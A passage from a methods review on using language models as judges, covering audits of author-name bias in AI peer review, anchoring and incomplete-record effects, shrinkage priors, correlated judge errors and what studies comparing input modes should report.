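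These estimates describe only ten papers, all already published in a selective journal, no matter how many responses the researchers collected. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on unpublished work, where more papers are close to rejection. The average could also differ for another ten papers if the effects vary by document, as they did in Popov's study.

### An audit that found no effect

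Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author identity. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 that were too recent to be in their training data. Each submission appeared with no authors listed, with authors from highly ranked universities, and with authors from invented institutions whose names suggested they were small and obscure.

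| Judge | No authors | Highly ranked university | Invented institution | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 | 0.06 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 | 0.05 |

These gaps are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about the same size as Howell and colleagues' penalties of 1.0% and 0.6%, yet the two studies reach opposite conclusions. With 402,500 responses, Howell and colleagues could distinguish such an effect from zero on their ten papers. Alharbi averaged three runs per condition and set no equivalence margin, so the result doesn't rule out an effect as large as Howell and colleagues'.

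The judges' scores also varied little with the quality of the paper. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. From the text alone, without authors, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. When a judge scores good and bad papers almost alike, a university's name has little room to make a difference, and a gap of 0.05 is a quarter of that 0.2-point range. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. The models caught 12% of them when asked only for a review and 22% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. The authors' identity made no significant difference to how many they caught, but this is not a strong test of fairness, because the models missed most of the errors whichever authors were named.

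Score ceilings have also obscured the effects of labels in other experiments. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models rate abstracts from 1 to 5, adding an invented CV or a famous scientist's name. Many abstracts already scored 5, so an impressive author could not raise their scores. The researchers therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Unimpressive CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive ones raised them, and the smallest model was the least affected.

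Selecting extreme scores is also a problem, because any change to the prompt will tend to raise unusually low scores and lower unusually high ones. Replacing the CV with an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would have shown how much of the change had nothing to do with the author.

In the pilot for *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), models playing a professor granted every researcher's request for an article or dataset, whatever the researcher's country, so the task could not reveal a preference. The study then made the models choose between two requests. The three large models clearly favoured researchers from the Global South, and the two small ones those from the Global North.

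The disagreement between Alharbi and Macharla Vasu and colleagues is more likely to come from their choice of institutions than from differences between fields, since both used submissions to the same machine learning conference. A model may have learned something unfavourable about a real university with a low ranking, but it can't have learned anything about an invented one. Alharbi acknowledges that the invented names tested unfamiliarity as much as low prestige. The two studies also used different models, and the strength of the preference varied widely even among the nine that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested.

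*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) reports a second null result. Five open models sorted 200 published papers into four journal tiers, seeing each paper with a prestigious affiliation, with a less prestigious one and with none. The affiliation had no statistically significant effect on any model's choices, though it came close for two (p = 0.054 and 0.08). The models mostly chose the middle two tiers, which again left little room for a label to change the result. The statistical test also treated the three versions of each paper as separate papers. Comparing the versions of each paper with one another would have made a small effect easier to find.

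Evidence from real authors is harder to interpret. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o read finance papers with the authors' names visible, and its scores helped predict which papers leading journals would publish, even after the researchers accounted for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts. So the scores contain information beyond the authors' standing. But the names may still have raised or lowered individual scores, and the study can't measure that because it didn't include a second version of each paper under another name.

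### A Nobel laureate and an unknown co-author

Human reviewers can respond to a name far more strongly than the models in these audits did. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper written by two of the team, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a researcher at the start of his career. Both worked at the same university, so the affiliation stayed constant. The journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the version they received named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. These are the recommendations of the 313 reviewers whose invitations had not named an author:

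| Author shown | Reject | Accept, or accept after minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The gap in rejections between the two names is 43 percentage points, compared with half a point between universities in Howell and colleagues' audit of GPT-4o mini. Much of this difference comes from the designs. A Nobel laureate and a novice differ more in prestige than Harvard and a state university. Almost half of the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject the finance paper, so a name could change many recommendations in either direction, whereas GPT-4o mini rarely recommended rejecting the *PNAS* papers. The human result also comes from a single paper, and Popov's findings with models suggest that it may not generalise well to others.

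*The present and future of peer review* also describes human reviewers' biases as highly sensitive to context. At one computing conference, reviewers who could see the names were more likely to accept papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who agreed to review after the invitation named Inoua as the author were milder than those who first saw his name on the manuscript, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous version.

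A fair comparison of people and models would have both judge the same texts under the same labels. Haverals and Martin did this for literary style and found that the labels swayed the models more than the people. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers for their ten papers, so their audit can't show whether GPT-4o mini was more or less biased than the people it would assist.

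## Choosing an input mode and limiting mode effects

Choosing an input mode starts with deciding what the score should describe. An author's name can change a score, and whether that is an error depends on what the score is for. A story competition should ignore its entrants' earlier books, but a library that has to choose 500 novels from 10,000 can reasonably take an author's earlier books into account.

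| What the score should describe | Suitable input | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the writing | The text, without title, author or other identifying information | The judge recognises the work |
| The work's standing among critics and readers | The title and author, ideally with actual reviews | The judge has little to recall, or invents a consensus |
| Whether a text agrees with its source | The text and the source | The judge relies on something else in the prompt |
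| A fact that only a record can supply | An up-to-date record | The record has gaps |
| Likely quality, when nobody can read everything closely | The text, with metadata as prior information | Equally good texts get different scores |

In their metadata-only prompt, Wang and Zhou ask what critics have concluded, which is a sensible way to measure a story's standing but a poor way to measure its writing. Some questions can't be answered from the text. A scientific paper usually reads the same before and after a journal retracts it, and an old regulation doesn't mention the one that later replaced it. Even a judge that reads the text well needs a record of such changes.

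### Metadata as prior information

A single reading of a story is an imprecise measurement. If an author's earlier stories averaged 4.0 and the new one gets 3.0, the new score is more likely to be too low than too high. Statisticians correct for this by moving the reading towards a prior, which they call shrinkage:

estimate = (1 − w) × reading + w × prior

Suppose two stories both score 3.0 on their texts alone. The first author's earlier work averages 4.0 and the second author's averages 2.5. If the text score and the author's average count equally (w = 0.5), the first story gets a final score of 3.5 and the second gets 2.75.

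The best weight depends on how reliable each source is. Let u be the standard deviation of the reading's error and v the standard deviation of an author's stories around the author's average. The average squared error is lowest when

w = u² / (u² + v²)

If u and v are both 0.5, then w is 0.5, and the typical error falls from 0.50 points with the reading alone to 0.35 with the estimate. This assumes that the prior is right on average and that the reading's errors are independent of it. If the judge recognised the author from the text, the reading already includes the author's reputation, and the formula counts it twice.

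The improvement is an average over many stories, and the formula disadvantages some authors. The two stories gave the judge equally good evidence, but their estimates differ by 0.75 points. Suppose each author writes a story that deserves 4.0. Over many readings, the first author's estimate will average 4.0 and the second author's only 3.25. So the formula undervalues excellent work by people with a weak record, which is the work a competition exists to find. A library may accept this because it mainly wants as many good books as possible, but an examiner shouldn't, because students are entitled to a mark based on their work rather than their past results.

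A more precise reading reduces the need for a prior. If all the error in the reading is noise between runs, averaging four runs cuts u² to a quarter. The best weight for the prior then falls to 0.2, and the two stories get 3.2 and 2.9. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that recur on every run, so in practice the best weight for the prior is above 0.2.

Where a prior is appropriate, the researcher should score the text and the metadata separately and combine the scores with a published weight. Anyone who objects to the prior can then set the metadata's weight to 0 and recalculate. A judge that receives both at once also combines them, but with an unknown weight that probably differs between texts, because the label effects in Popov's study varied between texts.

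### When the record has gaps

For facts that depend on a record, it seems safest to give the judge both the record and the texts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the technical standards of the internet. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, and when.

Four judges each had to say whether anything was wrong with an answer to a question about which document specified a certain topic on a certain date. The answer cited one document. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of that document and a newer one, but the abstracts did not include any sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In 48 cases, the cited document had already been replaced. When the judges also received the correct index entry, three caught all 48 errors and the fourth caught 47. A simple index lookup, without a language model, would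 also have caught all 48.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record entry: "in force" | Record entry: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
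|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although the texts were the same. This happened even though the record contained no false statements, since "no replacement recorded" was true. The drop happened again when the researchers deleted a second random half of the replacements. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, because it had lost only eight catches.

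The warning also led to false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers that cited a document which a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these as outdated from the texts alone, none with the record, and 8 again with the warning. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two in each case. They also used the texts less carefully than their correct flags suggest. Without a record, they flagged updated documents only when the old and new titles were nearly identical, so they may have treated resemblance as a sign of replacement.

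The judges did not comment on most of the errors they missed. When Shah and colleagues added a way to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other judges used it rarely or never. It is safer to have a program look up the record, a judge assess the texts without it, and a person examine the cases where the record and the judge disagree.

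Similarly, a judge that receives a story's title, author and text may score it mostly on the author's reputation, even if it could have assessed the text alone. To test for this, a researcher can put a famous author's name on both a good and a damaged version of an unfamiliar story. If the gap between the two scores is smaller than it is without the name, the judge is relying less on the text when it sees the name.

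### Choosing the evidence

Extra evidence can make a judge less accurate even when all of it is correct. Kumar and colleagues, who found that the source mattered more than the choice of judge, also tested the effect of giving the judge a reference answer. On news summaries, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. A judge with the original article scored 0.769. Adding a good summary written by a person lowered the score to 0.618, because the judge flagged many correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported. On questions with only one right answer, a reference answer helped, and judges scored higher with the reference answer alone than with the source alone (0.919 against 0.852).

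Fiction is closer to the summaries, because a good story can take even more forms than a good summary. A judge given a prize-winning story as a standard may therefore mark other stories down for differing from it.

The judge may not need the whole source to check facts. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. This method suits claims that a few sentences can confirm, but not judgements of a novel's pace or an argument's coherence, which depend on the whole text.

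A judge needs better inputs to give feedback than to score. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers after criticism from a judge, then used a program to count how many of the user's requirements the answers met.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 84% |
| Criticism from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, without criticism | 87% |
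| Criticism from a judge that also saw the user's instructions | 88% |

The judge that saw only the answer often criticised things that were right, and the models then made them wrong. A judge that knows only a story's title and author might still rank it sensibly against other well-known stories, but its advice on improving the story could be worse than no advice.

### What each remedy removes and leaves

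No single remedy removes every mode effect, so the choice depends on which effect matters most.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, labels and other explicit clues | Style, subject and a famous plot |
| Scoring the text before revealing the metadata | The label's influence on the first score | Recognition, and the first score's influence on later ones |
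| Averaging runs | Noise | Errors that recur on every run |
| Averaging models | Noise and some errors specific to one model | Errors that the models share |
| Calibration by mode | A constant shift between modes | Shifts that differ from text to text |
| An instruction to ignore the source | Part of its influence, in some tasks | An unknown remainder |

**Redaction.** *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) sets out a protocol for redacting much more than the title page. It removes acknowledgements, which often reveal who funded the work, and replaces self-citations with a generic marker so that reviewers can still assess how the manuscript uses earlier research. An editor checks phrases such as "in our previous work", because removing them automatically could damage the scientific content.

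Redaction can't remove a person's writing style or choice of problems. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that models can pick out a paper's author from a few likely candidates using very little anonymised text. Human reviewers can't do this reliably, though Howell and colleagues note that they often recognise senior authors. Popov lists clues that identify machine-written text, including watermarks, rhythm and characteristic words such as "load-bearing". Any redaction method should apply to every text in the comparison. Redacting only some of them would create a new mode effect, since a missing name can itself lower a score.

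**Scoring the text first.** The health sciences protocol also hides the authors' identities until an editor has approved the paper. A language model study can do the same by storing the text score before supplying any metadata. The second assessment needs a new session without the first score, because judges tend to adjust to earlier scores.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured this with 20 fixed texts and eight models. They added a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a score, which they picked at random from 0 to just under 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note, by up to 0.71 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The study can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the rest of the note. Still, it is another reason to doubt the agreement between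 SAGE's judge and validator if the validator received the judge's scores.

**Averaging.** Several judges are worth much less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Repeated votes by one model can be worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark, so nine votes would be worth barely more than one. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs.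 LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judging system.

Popov recommends averaging over several models and runs. In the filename study, averaging the three judges would leave a penalty for chatbot names of only about 0.06 points on the four human texts, because the judges' reactions to those names partly cancel. On the 90 machine-written texts, all three judges shared the penalty, so averaging would leave all of it, about 0.12 points.

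**Calibration by mode.** A researcher can score some texts in both modes, calculate the average difference and adjust later scores by that amount. This works if every text shifts by about the same amount. In Langfeldt and colleagues' departmental study, adding the average difference of 0.4 points to ChatGPT-4o's abstract scores would correct the average, but the scores of individual articles would typically still be off by 0.2. The calibration texts must also resemble the texts whose scores are being corrected, because a shift measured on Chekhov and Joyce is weak evidence of the shift for first novels.

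Wang and Zhou argue that agreement on rankings matters more than agreement on the absolute scale. That is reasonable for ranking stories with one judge, but not for applying a fixed cut-off or combining scores from two judges or two modes.

Telling the judge to disregard a source takes almost no effort, but the results vary. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it with GPT-4.1 on one summary. A note giving an earlier score lowered the rating by 0.43 points without a warning to disregard it and by 0.46 points with one. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. When GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages by whether they followed the rules, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and the warning eliminated the estimated loss.

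The warning about the incomplete record also worked for most of the judges. As Shah and colleagues point out, it may have helped that the warning named a specific defect and that the judge had other evidence to use. Neither condition holds when a prompt tells a judge to forget what it knows about Kafka. If the metadata are irrelevant, leaving them out is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore them.

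### Comparing famous works with new ones

Mode effects do the most damage when the input mode depends on the kind of text. Suppose a publisher ranks its classics alongside new submissions. For the classics, the judge receives the text, title and author. For the submissions, it receives only the text. The difference between the average scores is then

(quality of classics − quality of submissions) + (shift with metadata − shift without)

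If both groups deserve an average of 3.6, but a famous name raises scores by 0.2 points and a missing name lowers them by 0.1, the classics will average 3.8 and the submissions 3.5. The publisher will see a gap of 0.3 points where there is none. Adding more texts or runs will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias.

Wang and Zhou claim that SAGE suits new writing as well as famous works, which invites this kind of comparison. Similarly, if a historian scores older novels from their titles and recent ones from their texts, any change in average score where the method switches could be a mode effect. A comparison of human and machine writing has the same problem if only the human stories carry famous names.

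Removing the metadata from the classics is the best starting point because it puts every text in the same mode. The judge may still recognise the classics, so the researcher should report recognised and unrecognised works separately. Adding names to the submissions instead would give both groups the same prompt fields, but the judge would have background information only about the classic authors.

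If the metadata have to stay, the researcher can estimate how much names shift the scores in each group by scoring a sample from each with and without them. If the shift is similar in both groups, the researcher can subtract it. If the shifts differ, each group needs its own correction, and even then the scores of single works remain uncertain. Ranking the two groups separately may then be more honest than combining them in one list.

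### What to report and what to do with the result

A study that compares input modes should report:

- what the scores should describe, and any outside standard that the researchers checked them against;
- the exact input in each mode, including filenames, blank fields and how the text reached the judge;
- the full prompts, with every difference between modes other than the information supplied;
- the judge's version and settings, and the number of independent runs;
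- how often the judge recognised the work or author, and how often it abstained, for each group of texts;
- the equivalence margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers set it before they saw the scores;
- the average difference between modes with its 90% interval, overall and for each group;
- the limits of agreement, the correlations between modes within each group, and the correlations between runs;
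- any correction for mode, with the results before and after it;
- both scores for every text, so that others can calculate what the study left out.

A researcher can use these figures to classify the result. The classification may differ between groups, for example if the modes agree on famous stories but not on obscure ones. If the modes differ in both their averages and their rankings, the advice for reordered results applies. Scores compressed into a narrower range keep their order and count as shifted, but correcting them requires changing the slope as well as adding a constant. SAGE's published figures are inconclusive for single stories.

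| Result | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The 90% interval for the average difference and the limits of agreement for single texts both lie within the margin | Use the cheaper input, but only for the same purpose and for texts like those in the test |
| Shifted | The average difference is clearly larger than the margin, but the modes rank texts about as consistently as repeated runs do | Compare texts within one mode, or correct the shift with similar texts scored in both modes |
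| Reordered | The modes correlate clearly less than the noise between runs can explain | Choose the input that suits the purpose, and check it against an outside standard such as blind expert ratings |
| Inconclusive | The intervals are too wide to rule out a difference larger than the margin, or there are no repeated runs to show the noise | Don't mix or exchange the modes yet. Add texts to narrow the intervals and repeated runs to measure the noise |
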